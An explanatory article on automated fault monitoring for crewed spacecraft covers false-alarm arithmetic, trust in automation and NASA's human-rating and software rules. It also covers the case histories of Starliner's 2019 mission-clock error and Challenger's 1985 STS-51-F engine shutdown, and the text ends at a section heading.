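# Reliability and trust in the automated monitoring of crewed spacecraft

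## Who monitors a crewed spacecraft, and when a monitor deserves trust

A crewed spacecraft constantly sends measurements, called telemetry, to the ground, including cabin pressure, battery charge, pump speeds and valve positions. People in a control centre watch the telemetry day and night for signs of trouble, with the help of automated monitors. These are programs that examine telemetry and report signs of a fault or act on them. The simplest monitors compare one measurement with a fixed limit. Others combine many measurements, and some learn from past data what normal operation looks like. Whether people should rely on a monitor depends on how often it is wrong and on what they do when it raises an alarm.

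### Inside mission control

NASA directs its crewed flights from the Mission Control Center at Johnson Space Center in Houston. Flight controllers sit in the main control room, called the front room, where each console position is responsible for one spacecraft system or one part of the operation. Controllers staff the essential positions around the clock, in shifts. NASA's *The International Space Station* (2018), a book by the agency's flight directors, names six core systems that keep the station and its crew alive: power, computers, communications, attitude control (which way the station points), thermal control and life support. Other positions cover robotics, spacewalks and the daily timeline. The flight director leads the room and makes the decisions in real time, within objectives and constraints set by a management team above.

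Many controllers have had specialists in a back room who advise them on the details of one system. A separate group of engineers works in the Mission Evaluation Room. For the station, most come from NASA and from Boeing, which designed and built much of the American hardware, so they can find out how a pump behaved in testing or how software should respond in an unusual configuration. When something breaks, they gather the data and devise a fix. They normally work weekday office hours and staff the room around the clock only for major events and failures. A new spacecraft needs more of these engineers. For Artemis II, the crewed flight around the Moon, NASA's *Inside NASA's New Orion Mission Evaluation Room for Artemis II* (2025) describes a plan for 24 engineering consoles, usually with two engineers at each, in three daily shifts.

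Before the first long-term crew arrived in 2000, the full station team worked one nine-hour shift on weekdays, and a duty officer and a flight director watched the systems the rest of the time. Once people were aboard, the core positions were staffed continuously, though two controllers could cover all six core systems on quiet nights and weekends. NASA's 2006 fact sheet *Mission Control, Houston* lists about a dozen controllers in the station's front room and dozens more experts in the back rooms. In 2010, with assembly nearly over, NASA merged several positions, reducing the six core jobs to four, and most positions gave up their back room except during major activities. The flight directors say this was possible because the station had matured and its configuration changed less often, and they do not credit better monitoring software.

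### What a controller does in a shift

Controllers send commands as well as watching telemetry. Control teams around the world send the station about 50,000 commands a day, according to NASA's flight directors. On a typical shuttle day the figure was under 500, because the astronauts threw most of the switches themselves. Controllers also follow the day's timeline, work through procedures, and listen to several voice channels at once over a headset, ready to stop what they are doing when the crew calls.

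When something goes wrong, controllers turn first to the flight rules, a book of decisions that they and managers agreed on in advance for when there is no time to argue. If no rule fits, the flight director consults the management team or, if time is short, acts to protect the crew and the vehicle. Unlike some other industries, mission control has no separate operator who watches safety in real time. The flight rules and the training are supposed to cover that. Training a controller takes several years, and certified controllers still divide their time between the console and an office where they plan and train, as Van Cise, a NASA flight director, explains in *Insights from NASA's International Space Station Mission Control*.

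So the person who receives an alarm is usually in the middle of something else. This matters for the arithmetic of false alarms below.

### Limit checks and onboard alarms

The station has over 250,000 individually identified telemetry items and commands, according to *A Data Abstraction Architecture for Mission Operations* (Bell, Kortenkamp and Zaientz, 2010). Nobody can read that much data, so software checks it first. Its basic tool is the limit check, which tests whether one measurement is within a fixed range. If a coolant line should stay below 6 degrees, the check flags a reading of 6.1 but not 5.9.

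Real rules are often a little more complex. Bell and colleagues programmed the flight rule for deciding when a smoke detector on the station is dirty. Their software calculates a "percent tripped" from two of the detector's voltages and a constant that engineers had determined by experiment. It then averages that figure over a period to reduce the effect of any one noisy reading. Below 40% the detector is fine, between 40% and 50% it is dirty and needs servicing, and above 50% it must be switched off. Finally, the software compares this result with telemetry showing whether the detector is off, to check whether the team is following the rule.

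At that time, flight rules were word-processor documents, and no software monitored compliance with them. Bell and colleagues ran their program on live telemetry from one detector, then on a hand-built file of values that broke the rule. The program detected the violation. This is decent evidence that engineers can turn a written rule into a working monitor. Estimating how often the monitor would be wrong over a year of operation would take far more data than one planted violation.

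The station's computers also run limit checks, because the crew may have to react before anyone on the ground can help. When a check fails, the caution-and-warning system sounds an alarm on board and ranks it by urgency, with fire, loss of cabin pressure and toxic air at the top. Flight controllers in Houston see the same alarms on a summary display.

Limit checks are easy to understand, and an engineer can say exactly why one went off. But because each check uses a fixed range, narrowing it to catch more faults also causes more false alarms from harmless variation. A component can also deteriorate for months while its readings stay within even a narrow range. Learned monitors are one attempt to detect this gradual deterioration.

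### Advice and authority

An advisory monitor can only inform people. A monitor with authority can act on the vehicle without human approval, for instance by closing a valve or shutting down a pump. A redline is a limit that triggers automatic action.

There is a range between the two. *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems* (Freed, Bonasso and colleagues, about 2005) cites the engineer Thomas Sheridan's scale of ten degrees of automation, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that chooses and carries out the task while ignoring the human. A monitor can also move along the scale during its working life. The paper describes a test at Johnson Space Center of a system for recycling waste water, in which the control software automatically shut down one processor whenever its pressure fell too low. Midway through the test, engineers found that they had to flush some of the processor's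 tubes by hand, which lowered the pressure. The programmers added a button to signal that flushing was under way. For twenty minutes after someone pressed it, the software would issue the shutdown warning but take no action, and then automatic shutdown would resume.

A monitor with the authority to turn equipment off can do more harm than an advisory one, because a mistake leaves the vehicle without that equipment instead of just wasting someone's time. The case for giving a monitor this authority is strongest when a fault develops faster than a person can respond, or when the spacecraft is out of contact.

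### Missed detections, false alarms and a worked example

A monitor can fail by not reporting a real fault, called a missed detection, or by reporting a fault that does not exist, called a false alarm. Designers can usually trade one for the other by moving an alarm limit, but how much each matters in practice depends on how rare real faults are.

Take an invented example; the numbers come from no actual spacecraft. A monitor checks one system once a minute, which makes 525,600 checks a year. It raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks. The system has two real faults a year, and the monitor catches 95% of them. Then, in an average year:

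- false alarms: 525,600 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 53
- true alarms: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9
- share of alarms that are real: 1.9 ÷ (1.9 + 52.6) ≈ 3.5%

A monitor that is right on 99.99% of uneventful checks is therefore wrong about 96 of every 100 times it raises an alarm. Statisticians call this a base-rate effect. It happens because uneventful minutes outnumber faulty ones by so much that even a tiny false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than true ones.

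Even if the monitor caught every fault, the share of alarms that are real would rise only from 3.5% to 3.7%. To make half the alarms real, designers would have to cut false alarms to about one in 277,000 checks, some 28 times fewer. One way to do this is to wait for the signal to persist, as the smoke-detector rule does with its average. If errors in successive minutes were independent, requiring two bad checks in a row would nearly eliminate false alarms, though it would delay alarms by a minute. Errors are often not independent, however, because a broken sensor gives the same wrong reading every minute. A controller also rarely has just one monitor, and a hundred like this one would produce about 14 false alarms a day.

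The example also shows why the rate of missed detections is harder to prove than the rate of false alarms. Engineers can measure false alarms through shadow operation, in which the monitor runs on live data while people still make the decisions. A year of this would produce about 53 false alarms, enough for a fair estimate of the rate. But ten years would bring only 20 real faults, of which a monitor that detects 95% of faults would miss one on average. A monitor that detects only 85% would still have about an 18% chance of missing no more than one. A decade of good service therefore could not reliably distinguish the two monitors, so the evidence on missed detections has to come from other sources, such as simulated faults, recordings of old failures or analysis of the design.

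### Calibrated trust

How much should a controller trust a monitor whose error rates are known? In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research in psychology and engineering, Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is what the person then does. An operator can trust a system without relying on it, for example when there is no time to switch it on.

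Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to over-reliance, which Lee and See call misuse. In one of their examples, the automated navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Too little trust leads to under-reliance, or disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

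Lee and See add that trust should be specific to particular functions and conditions, rather than placed in the machine as a whole. The invented monitor's silence, for example, deserves far more trust than its alarms. A controller who takes silence to mean that all is well will miss a fault about once in ten years, while one who takes every alarm as real will be wrong about once a week. Calibrated trust here means relying on the monitor when it is silent and treating each alarm as a reason for a quick check. The danger is that after fifty fruitless checks the controller will stop checking and ignore a real alarm.

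A trusting temperament does not necessarily lead to over-reliance on automation. In one experiment that Lee and See discuss, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. This may be because trusting people adjust better to what a system can do, though Lee and See leave this open.

Lee and See group the information people base trust on into performance (what the system has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. A monitor of rare faults has few chances to build a performance record, so trust in it has to depend more on understanding how it works.

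In *Becoming Earth Independent* (about 2016), NASA research engineer Marquez notes that designers often treat humans as the primary backup for automation. She also cites research in which more automation improved routine performance but worsened people's awareness of the situation and their performance when the automation failed. If that holds in mission control, the people backing up a more reliable monitor will be less prepared to take over when it fails.

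### Why mission managers refused intelligent software

Freed and colleagues tried to explain why NASA so seldom flew "intelligent control software", their term for programs that receive a goal and choose the actions to reach it. Their best-known case is Remote Agent, which flew on the uncrewed probe Deep Space 1. Its developers had meant it to control the spacecraft for the whole mission, but managers limited it to partial control during two non-critical weeks. Earth Observing 1, an uncrewed satellite, received such software only after its main mission was over.

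Freed and colleagues think the managers' reluctance is easy to understand. Such software makes decisions too complex for conventional programs, so outsiders find its behaviour hard to inspect and evaluate. Much of it began as research code, shaped partly by its writers' need to publish. The rest was custom-built for a single mission, which would be its first real use. Testing could not make up for this lack of earlier use. Airliner makers flight-test their automation extensively before it enters service, and a pilot can take over from it afterwards, but spacecraft fly too rarely for such testing and leave less room for error. Software that adapts to circumstances must also be tested in far more situations. Programs that run many tasks at once can fail because of the exact timing between tasks, and ordinary tests easily miss these failures. Remote Agent failed this way in flight when two parts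 of the software each waited for the other and its executive component locked up.

In *Challenges and Opportunities for Autonomous Systems in Space* (2011), Frost, of NASA's Ames Research Center, writes more impatiently that adoption of autonomous systems was slow even though they had succeeded whenever missions used them. The two accounts are compatible, but the record of success he describes is weaker evidence than it seems, because managers had confined the best-known trials to periods when a failure would have done little harm.

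Freed and colleagues propose three remedies. The first is formal verification, in which a tool systematically checks the possible behaviours of a program or a model of it. According to the version of the paper in NASA's archive, this method had found five timing errors in part of Remote Agent that extensive testing missed. A later study concluded that better tools would very likely have caught the error that occurred in flight. The second remedy is variable autonomy, which lets managers hand over control in small steps. They might first let the software adjust the timing of planned actions, then their order, then let it choose the method, and only later the goals. The third is long use, which exposes bugs and gives people time to learn a system's limits.

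The water-recycling test is the developers' main evidence for long-term use. The software handled about 200 sensors and actuators and ran unattended for 6,684 of 6,768 hours. The engineers kept someone there overnight for the first three months, then decided they could go home. This is encouraging but limited evidence of reliability. The developers wrote the account themselves, the system was on the ground with nobody's life depending on it, and hours of running do not measure how many faults the software caught.

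Freed and colleagues report that about every six weeks, bad data from the wider network cut off the upper layer of the software from the layer that ran the pumps. This happened at night, after the last check. The pumps kept their last settings, which in one case ruined a set of filter membranes. The remedy was a very simple monitor with authority to act, a timer that put the equipment into a safe state if no message had arrived for about five minutes. As the engineers came to trust the system more, they rarely looked at the running hardware, so when an anomaly occurred they needed considerable time to work out what state the system was in. The programmers had to build new displays and alarms to help them catch up.

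## NASA's human-rating rules and Starliner's uncrewed test flight in 2019

NASA's managers had been reluctant to let software run even an uncrewed probe, but by 2011 the agency wanted far more automation from the companies competing to carry astronauts to the space station. Dempsey, Van Cise and colleagues explain in *Automated Software for Crewed Spacecraft* (2021) that NASA required that critical systems be able to run by themselves and that the crew be able to override the automation in every phase of flight. NASA eventually chose SpaceX's Dragon and Boeing's Starliner. Both made test flights without a crew in 2019, and a software error kept Starliner from reaching the station.

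Before astronauts fly on a new vehicle, NASA must certify that it is safe enough to carry people, a process called human rating. The rules for human rating and NASA's separate rules for software determine what counts as proof that automation is safe.

### The documents

NASA's procedure for human rating is NPR 8705.2. Revision C took effect in July 2017. Its expiry date is July 2024 in an older NASA list of directives and July 2025 in a newer one, so NASA has extended it at least once. Neither list shows a successor. The NASA Administrator grants the human-rating certificate before the first crewed flight, and it covers only the kinds of mission that the project has defined.

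NASA (2023) moved the engineering requirements out of that procedure into a separate standard, *NASA Technical Requirements for Human-Rating*, without changing them. The agency's experts had already proposed many changes, but NASA left these for a later revision meant to suit its Moon and Mars plans and its commercial partnerships.

Two more documents deal with software. *NASA Software Engineering Requirements* (NPR 7150.2D; NASA, 2022), which runs until March 2027, sets out how projects must plan, write and test software. NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (NASA-STD-8739.8B; 2022) covers the checks that safety staff and outside reviewers make on the developers' work. Contractors have to follow the software engineering requirements only as far as their contracts provide. The 2022 version of those requirements does not apply to software begun earlier, so it did not govern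 Starliner's 2019 flight, but it is still useful for asking which safeguards would have caught the error.

### Fault tolerance, alarms and override

NASA requires a crewed system to survive at least one failure without a catastrophic event, which it defines as a death, a permanent disability, or the loss of a major part of the vehicle that could lead to either. Engineers analyze the design to decide whether a particular hazard needs more protection. They can exempt parts that are impractical to duplicate, such as the walls of a pressure vessel, if they build in approved safety margins. They cannot count emergency equipment as fault tolerance. A fire extinguisher, for example, is useful once a fire has started, but the fire may overwhelm it.

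A spare does not always add protection, because two identical computers running the same program will probably respond to an unforeseen situation in the same wrong way. NASA therefore distinguishes similar redundancy from dissimilar redundancy, in which the backup works differently. For example, the Russian Soyuz capsule can fall back on a simpler ballistic re-entry if it loses its main attitude control.

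NASA has a separate requirement for software. Developers must try to prevent dangerous behaviour, but NASA concedes that it is very hard to prove that a complex program is free of it. The vehicle must therefore also be able to contain errors in critical software, including wrong outputs, wherever they could be catastrophic. The right method depends on the phase of flight and on how quickly the error would cause harm.

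NASA also requires the system to detect and announce faults that affect critical equipment or the crew's health, but sets no maximum rate for missed detections or false alarms. The hypothetical monitor with 53 false alarms a year would therefore not break this rule.

NASA requires the vehicle to monitor the rocket during launch and start an abort automatically if it detects an impending catastrophic failure, because a person would react too late. The crew and the ground must each be able to start an abort as well, since they will probably have more data than the automatic system.

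The crew must also be able to override high-level automation, unless switching to manual control would cause a catastrophe. They must be able to steer the spacecraft by hand, except during the early part of launch, when the rocket has so little margin that they could only follow the computer's guidance. Choosing from a menu of options offered by the automatic guidance does not count as manual control. The engineering rules for safety-critical software also require at least two independent operator actions for an override, so that a single slip cannot switch off a protection.

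Under NASA's human-rating standard, an automated function works without a human. An autonomous vehicle works without help from Earth, but its crew may be doing the work. The functions that keep a crew alive must be autonomous. Dempsey and colleagues often use "autonomous" to mean "automated" in NASA's sense.

### Limits on the chance of losing a crew

NASA also limits the calculated probability that a mission will kill its crew. The safety threshold is the lowest level of safety it will tolerate for a given mission, and the safety goal is a more distant target for missions it flies repeatedly. The technical standard contains no figures for either. The head of the responsible directorate defines both, along with how confident analysts must be that the vehicle complies, and the Administrator approves all three.

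For commercial crew flights, the limit on the risk of losing the crew is usually given as 1 in 270 per mission. At that risk, a series of ten missions would have about a 3.6% chance of losing at least one crew.

The requirement on probabilities does not mention software, so it sets no share of this allowance for software error. Suppose analysts put the combined risk from broken hardware, space debris and everything else they can estimate at 1 in 300. To keep the total within 1 in 270, software could add no more than 1 in 2,700. No new capsule flies often enough for anyone to measure a risk that small.

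Software is also hard to include in such a calculation. Engineers can estimate a pump's failure rate by running it on a test stand until it wears out, but a coding mistake is present from the start and does harm whenever the right conditions arise. The probability of that harm depends largely on how likely the testers were to overlook the mistake and how likely those conditions are, and neither is easy to estimate.

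NASA warns that a calculated probability is never enough to show that a system is safe. Projects must also list the main contributors to the risk, explain how they control each hazard, and justify any phase of flight that lacks a backup or a way to abort. For software, the requirement to contain errors therefore matters most, because a vehicle's calculated risk could meet the numerical limit even if its code had a serious error.

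### Test evidence for safety-critical software

NASA sorts software into six classes, from A for human-rated space systems to F for general office and business computing. Each system takes the highest class that applies to it. An organisation that writes Class A software must be rated at least level 3 on the Capability Maturity Model, an industry scale for how disciplined a developer's working methods are.

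Projects must decide separately whether software is safety-critical. Under NASA's criteria, software is safety-critical if it can contribute to a hazard, control or mitigate one, run a safety-critical function, or limit the damage afterwards. Software that detects, reports and corrects a potentially hazardous state also qualifies. A monitor with authority to close a valve and stop a leak clearly meets these criteria. An advisory monitor is a less obvious case because it corrects nothing by itself, but it seems to qualify if the project relies on its alarms to control a hazard.

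Safety-critical software must start in a known safe state and be able to put the system into one. It must check its inputs and outputs for errors, confirm that the necessary conditions are met before carrying out a critical command, and reject commands that arrive in a dangerous order. It must also respond to abnormal conditions quickly enough to prevent harm.

Testers then have to satisfy a demanding standard called modified condition/decision coverage. They must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome while the other conditions stay the same. Take a program that closes a valve if the pressure is low and at least one of two sensors, A and B, is healthy. Four tests are enough:

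| Test | Pressure low? | A healthy? | B healthy? | Valve closes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the pressure, tests 1 and 3 only in sensor A, and tests 3 and 4 only in sensor B. The result differs within each pair, so each condition affects it independently. Trying every combination would take eight tests.

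This is good evidence that the testers have exercised the logic. But all four tests could still pass if an engineer had entered the wrong pressure limit or if another program supplied a wrong but plausible value.

NASA also limits the complexity of safety-critical code. Each component may have no more than 15 independent paths through it unless an authorized person approves an exception. Errors are easier to find in simpler code, which is also easier to test thoroughly.

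NASA requires independent verification and validation of the software in its highest category of projects and some others. Reviewers check that the software matches its written requirements (verification) and does what its users need (validation). They must be independent of the developers in their technical work, management and funding. They get access to the source code, and the project must answer each problem they raise. Only NASA's chief of safety can relax this requirement for a project.

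### How a learned monitor fits the rules

The human-rating standard does not mention machine learning, but a learned monitor that controlled a hazard would have to meet the same requirements as an ordinary limit check. NASA defines software broadly, to include programs, rules and their associated data, and judges whether software is safety-critical by what it does.

Some of the evidence would mean much less for a learned monitor. Unlike a limit check, a learned monitor depends on numbers that a training program has fitted to past data. In a neural network, one common type, the code that applies those numbers is mostly multiplication and addition, with few yes-or-no decisions. A handful of tests could therefore reach full coverage of that code and reveal almost nothing about which faults the monitor would miss.

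Tracing poses a similar problem. For Class A software, developers have to trace each requirement to the part of the design that meets it, then to the code, and separately to the test. With a learned monitor, they could trace a requirement to the program as a whole, but seldom to individual parameters. NASA's rules for automatically generated source code offer a partial precedent. They require projects to check the tool that generates the code, keep track of the data that goes into it, and define the limits on how the tool may be used. With similar rules for a learned monitor, people would at least know which data shaped it and when to ignore it.

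The requirement to contain dangerous software behaviour is much easier to apply to a learned monitor, because it does not depend on how the program was written. A project could keep the monitor advisory, or use a simple independent check to limit what the monitor can do. This may be the most practical way to use a learned monitor under the present rules, but the project would still need a way to show that it detects enough faults to be worth having.

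### Who does what on Starliner

Starliner's automation was conventional software. Three programs called sequencers ran through lists of commands from launch until the vehicle shut down after landing. One controlled the vehicle's movement, another its pointing, and the third everything else. A sequencer moved to its next step when the vehicle met a trigger condition, such as reaching a certain altitude or distance from the station. It issued the same commands that a flight controller could send. The sequencers ran independently but had to work together, because a burn, or engine firing, requires the vehicle to point the right way at the right moment.

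If all went well, astronauts would have almost nothing to do except release the parachutes after landing, a task NASA kept manual because it worried that software might release them while the capsule was still in the air. The crew had a larger role when something went wrong. If the cabin leaked during launch, for example, the crew or ground controllers would decide whether to abort, because the designers did not want software to start such a risky manoeuvre over a problem in the spacecraft. A separate system on the Atlas V rocket could start an abort automatically if the rocket was failing too fast for a person to respond.

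NASA's commercial crew rules generally required protection against two failures, or against one failure if there was also a backup of a different kind. Boeing sometimes counted the crew's actions towards meeting this requirement. The test flight had no crew, so it lacked that protection.

According to Dempsey and colleagues, ground controllers mostly took the crew's place, which avoided adding hardware for a single flight. This worked only where controllers had a radio link and enough time to recognise a problem and act. Boeing changed the software for a few cases that needed a faster response, such as the failure of a flight computer close to the station. During the approach, the station's crew would also have watched Starliner's telemetry and commanded an abort if the spacecraft exceeded preset limits.

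Controllers also planned a check that did not rely on Starliner's own calculations. They would run raw measurements from the sensors that tracked the station through separate navigation software and compare the results with Starliner's, so they would know of any disagreement before the vehicle got too close. The check applied dissimilar redundancy to a calculation, and the same approach would have been useful elsewhere on the flight.

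Controllers could block a step in the automated sequence, force the sequencer past a step on which it had stuck, or make it jump to another sequence, such as an emergency landing. Near the station, Starliner would stop and wait until they told it to continue. Controllers could also send up a new flight plan, but preparing and testing one normally took months, and the trip to the station took only one to three days. Changing individual values was much quicker, though people still had to verify every new value and sometimes run the changed software in a simulator for hours.

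### Learning how the automation fails

NASA had introduced automation on the space station's core systems over several years, beginning with simple programs that looked for particular failures. Starliner was automated from the start, so its controllers had to learn the whole system at once. Boeing had hired NASA's flight operations staff to run its missions, and they joined early enough to influence the software. They were also responsible for the human-readable file that became the sequencers' instructions. About a year before the flight, the full control team began running simulations with a draft of that file.

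These simulations exposed problems that are not obvious from a list of commands. After a failure, a sequencer could wait indefinitely for a signal from the broken equipment or switch off the last working unit of a redundant system.

In one simulated return to Earth, controllers blocked a step that they knew would not work properly. They did not realise that the step's trigger also held back the commands after it. Blocking the step removed the trigger, so those commands ran immediately, and the team had to undo several preparations for re-entry by hand.

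The automation had taken over much of the routine work, but the team concluded that someone in the control room had to monitor it. They gave this new job to the flight activities officer, who on earlier missions had built the timelines for the crew and the ground. The officer followed the sequencers' progress and worked out where a failure might stop them later.

One aim of Starliner's automation was to reduce the number of people on the ground, but a count of consoles leaves out some of the demands on the team. The operations team was small by design, yet a manual burn used more of its resources and relied heavily on its experience. The programme had also underestimated the work of shaping and testing the automation when it assigned staff and money, so the team kept having to choose between software changes and other tasks.

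Marquez warned that people often perform worse when automation they rely on fails. Starliner's controllers had some protection against this because they had spent months trying to make the automation fail. Dempsey and colleagues credit that preparation for the rescue in December 2019. All four are NASA flight directors, and two of them were on duty in the control room when the controllers commanded the manual burn, so they are not neutral. However, their account also includes the team's mistakes.

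### The wrong clock

Starliner lifted off on 20 December 2019. The rocket released it exactly where planned, on a path that required one more burn to reach a stable orbit. To simplify the calculations, designers had scheduled this burn for a fixed mission elapsed time, the time since liftoff. It was the only event in the flight that depended directly on the mission elapsed time clock.

Because of a software error, Starliner's clock had started about 11 hours before liftoff. If the burn was due half an hour into the flight, the clock would have read about 11 and a half hours by then. The software set the correct planned time for ignition, but by the clock that time had already passed, and so had the time to turn the spacecraft into position. Each sequencer followed its instructions correctly, but from the wrong starting time. The burn did not take place as planned, and nobody on the Boeing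 team had realised that the clock was wrong.

Controllers turned to a contingency plan that did not require them to know the cause, and sent up values for a manual burn. To carry it out properly, they also had to send several commands to synchronise the movement and pointing sequencers, but interference kept breaking the satellite link and ignition came before they had finished. Starliner began firing its thrusters while keeping its solar panels towards the Sun, instead of pointing its main engines in the best direction. Further commands only partly corrected this, and the spacecraft used far more propellant than planned.

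Once Starliner had reached a safe altitude, the controllers stopped the burn to save the remaining propellant. About one orbit later they made another small burn, which showed that they had full control of the spacecraft's movement again. Starliner had slightly too little propellant left to reach the station and return. It landed in New Mexico after about 49 hours. It carried out the final burn, re-entry and landing automatically, and the only human action was the planned command to release the parachutes.

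Engineers found a second software error during the flight, so Dempsey and colleagues are too generous when they describe the automated operations in orbit as flawless. They do not discuss this error.

The clock error shows why it helps for a check to work differently from the system it checks. A backup computer using the same wrong time would not have caught the error. A simple check at liftoff could have detected that the clock did not read zero, and another could have rejected an ignition time in the past. The designers had put cross-checks between the sequencers elsewhere in the software but not here, because they had not anticipated a burn time that had already passed. Boeing planned to add the missing cross-checks before the next flight.

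A continuous test run from the countdown through the first burn, with the clock starting exactly as it would on launch day, should have exposed the error. Tests covering every decision in each program might still have missed it, since the sequencers' logic worked as intended. Dempsey and colleagues do not explain why the error survived their simulations. They do say that simulators in general can hide such problems, because their software may lag behind the version that will fly and their models of the hardware are often simplified.

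Under the 2022 rules, safety-critical software must check its inputs and the conditions for critical commands. Either check could have caught the error if applied to the clock. But someone still has to suspect that a particular input could be wrong, and people can easily assume that a mission clock is right.

Astronauts aboard could have taken control without the satellite link that ground controllers needed. NASA requires manual override partly for such situations. It is uncertain whether a crew would have recognised the problem in time, and this uncrewed flight could not test that. The crewed test, which Boeing had planned for 2020, did not take place until 2024.

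## Automatic engine shutdown on the Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle's three main engines ran for about eight and a half minutes on the way to orbit, helped for the first two minutes by a pair of solid-fuel boosters. Each engine had its own computer, which NASA called the main engine controller. Its software sent instructions to the engine's valves 50 times a second and had the authority to shut the engine down during launch.

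### Redlines and sensor voting

The redlines mainly protected two high-pressure turbopumps, which forced hydrogen and oxygen into the combustion chamber. The fuel pump turned at about 35,000 revolutions per minute and the oxygen pump at about 28,000, according to NASASpaceflight's *AHMS* (2006). A pump that broke up at that speed could throw fragments through the engine and into the rest of the vehicle. In about the first 1,200 ground firings, engineers counted 27 major incidents, even though automatic limits were in force and people were watching the instruments.

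The engine computer compared a few measurements with redlines. The values below come from NASA's *Booster Standard Console Procedures* (2005), the manual for the flight controllers who monitored the engines. The two vibration limits did not take effect until 2007.

| Measurement | Typical reading | Shutdown limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gas leaving the fuel pump's turbine | 616 °C | above 760 °C |
| Gas leaving the oxygen pump's turbine | 405 °C | above 649 °C or below 127 °C |
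| Helium pressure in the oxygen pump's seal | 214 psi | below 159 psi |
| Combustion chamber pressure | 2,870 psi | more than 200 psi below the commanded level |
| Fuel pump vibration | under 2 g | above 8 g |
| Oxygen pump vibration | under 2 g | above 4 g |

Several sensors took each measurement, and engineers described them as voting. The computer first disqualified any sensor with an implausible reading, which usually meant a broken wire. It then shut the engine down only if the readings from all the remaining sensors for that measurement were past the redline.

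This rule protects against one sensor that reads too high, but in 1985 each fuel pump had only two temperature sensors. Once the computer had disqualified one, the other could shut the engine down alone.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that during one launch each sensor has a 1 in 100 chance of failing obviously, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of drifting to a believable but false reading above the redline. If the failures are independent, the chance of a false shutdown is:

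- both sensors drift: 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001
- one fails obviously and the other drifts: 2 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00002

The total is about 1 in 48,000, far lower than the 1 in 1,000 for a single sensor, but the second case accounts for about 95% of it. The voting rule also makes missed detections more likely, because one sensor stuck at a normal reading can block the shutdown of a failing engine.

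The harm done by a false shutdown depends on when it happens. On 12 July 1985, a slow coolant valve in one of Challenger's engines led to a shutdown of all three just after ignition, while the shuttle was still on the launch pad. The valve was a real problem, but even a false alarm at that point would only have delayed the launch. In flight, a shuttle that lost an engine had to return to the launch site, cross the Atlantic to land, or continue to a lower orbit than planned, depending on how far it had got. If it lost a second engine, it might have no runway within reach.

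### The shutdown on STS-51-F

Challenger lifted off on mission STS-51-F on 29 July, 17 days after the launch-pad shutdown. The fuel pumps' temperature sensors were very thin platinum wires. Platinum's electrical resistance rises with temperature, so damage that raised a wire's resistance would cause a falsely high temperature reading.

Two minutes after liftoff, one of the two sensors on the centre engine began to show signs of failing, according to NASA's *STS 51-F National Space Transportation System Mission Report* (1985). The second sensor failed about a minute and a half later, and the computer disqualified it. The first sensor's reading kept drifting upwards. At 5 minutes 43 seconds it passed the redline while still plausible, and the computer shut the engine down.

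The pump was almost certainly healthy. If it had been running hot, flight controllers would have expected an oxidizer valve to open further, but the valve had not moved. The discharge pressures were also normal, according to *Sensors cited as cause of center engine shutdown on 51-F* (1985), an article in the newsletter of NASA's Houston center.

The crew had a three-position switch for the redlines. ENABLE kept automatic shutdown active and INHIBIT disabled it. In AUTO, the normal setting for launch, automatic shutdown was active until one engine failed, and the shuttle's main computers then inhibited it on the other two. This happened on STS-51-F, so for a time a bad sensor could not shut down either remaining engine.

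In Houston, Brian Perry, the flight controller responsible for the trajectory, recommended continuing to a lower orbit, called an abort to orbit. About 23 seconds after the shutdown, Challenger began burning about 1,900 kg of its manoeuvring propellant, mainly to lose weight. Seven minutes after launch, it had enough speed to reach a European runway on a single engine. Jenny Howard, the flight controller responsible for the engines, then had the crew turn the redlines back on, because Challenger could now survive another shutdown.

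Just after eight minutes, Challenger passed the last point at which it could lose another engine and still both drop its external tank safely and land across the Atlantic. Seconds later, the reading from one of the two temperature sensors on engine 3 passed the redline and soon became implausible. Howard had now lost three of the six sensors, and the reading from the other sensor on engine 3 was rising towards the redline. If that reading crossed the redline, engine 3 could shut down as well.

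Howard called, "Limits to inhibit." The flight director, Cleon Lacefield, repeated the call to the astronaut who spoke to the crew, and that astronaut radioed it to Challenger. Both engines ran until their planned cutoff at 9 minutes 42 seconds. Challenger reached an orbit of about 200 by 265 km, and later burns raised it to about 315 km. The mission lasted a day longer than planned.

It is less certain that Howard's call prevented a second shutdown. According to the newsletter, the last sensor on engine 3 came close to the redline, while NASA's mission report says only that it stayed within limits. These accounts are compatible, but neither shows that the sensor would have crossed the redline. Tom Holloway, who headed the flight directors' office, told the newsletter that the call could have saved the shuttle, but nobody could say whether the sensor would have shut the engine down.

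### What Howard had to go on

Each engine computer monitored only its own engine and applied its temperature redline without checking other measurements. Howard could see data from all three engines at once, and the same kind of sensor was failing on two of them. These sensors had also failed on earlier flights. The Los Angeles Times' *Longstanding Problem Caused Engine Shutdown Last Month* traced the problem to the high temperatures used to join the sensor's parts during manufacturing, which weakened the wire. The manufacturer, Rocketdyne, had developed a gentler process by the spring of 1984 but spent much of the time until August 1985 testing it. The first sensors made this way flew on the mission after STS-51-F.

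The calculation above is correct only if the sensors fail independently. These sensors shared a defect, so the second one added much less protection than calculated.

Howard could also compare the temperatures with other measurements. The engine computer received the discharge pressures too, but the temperature redline did not use them. A rule that required a second sign of overheating would probably have kept the centre engine running, though it might also have delayed a necessary shutdown.

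Finally, Howard knew what another shutdown would mean for the flight. Even perfect temperature sensors could not have provided this information, because it depended on Challenger's speed and position and on how many engines were running. However, a computer in Houston was already recalculating the abort options every second. Machines held much of the information behind Howard's decision, and her job was to put it together. Engineers could in principle have written software to do the same, but they would have had to foresee this combination of failures.

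### A monitor for vibration

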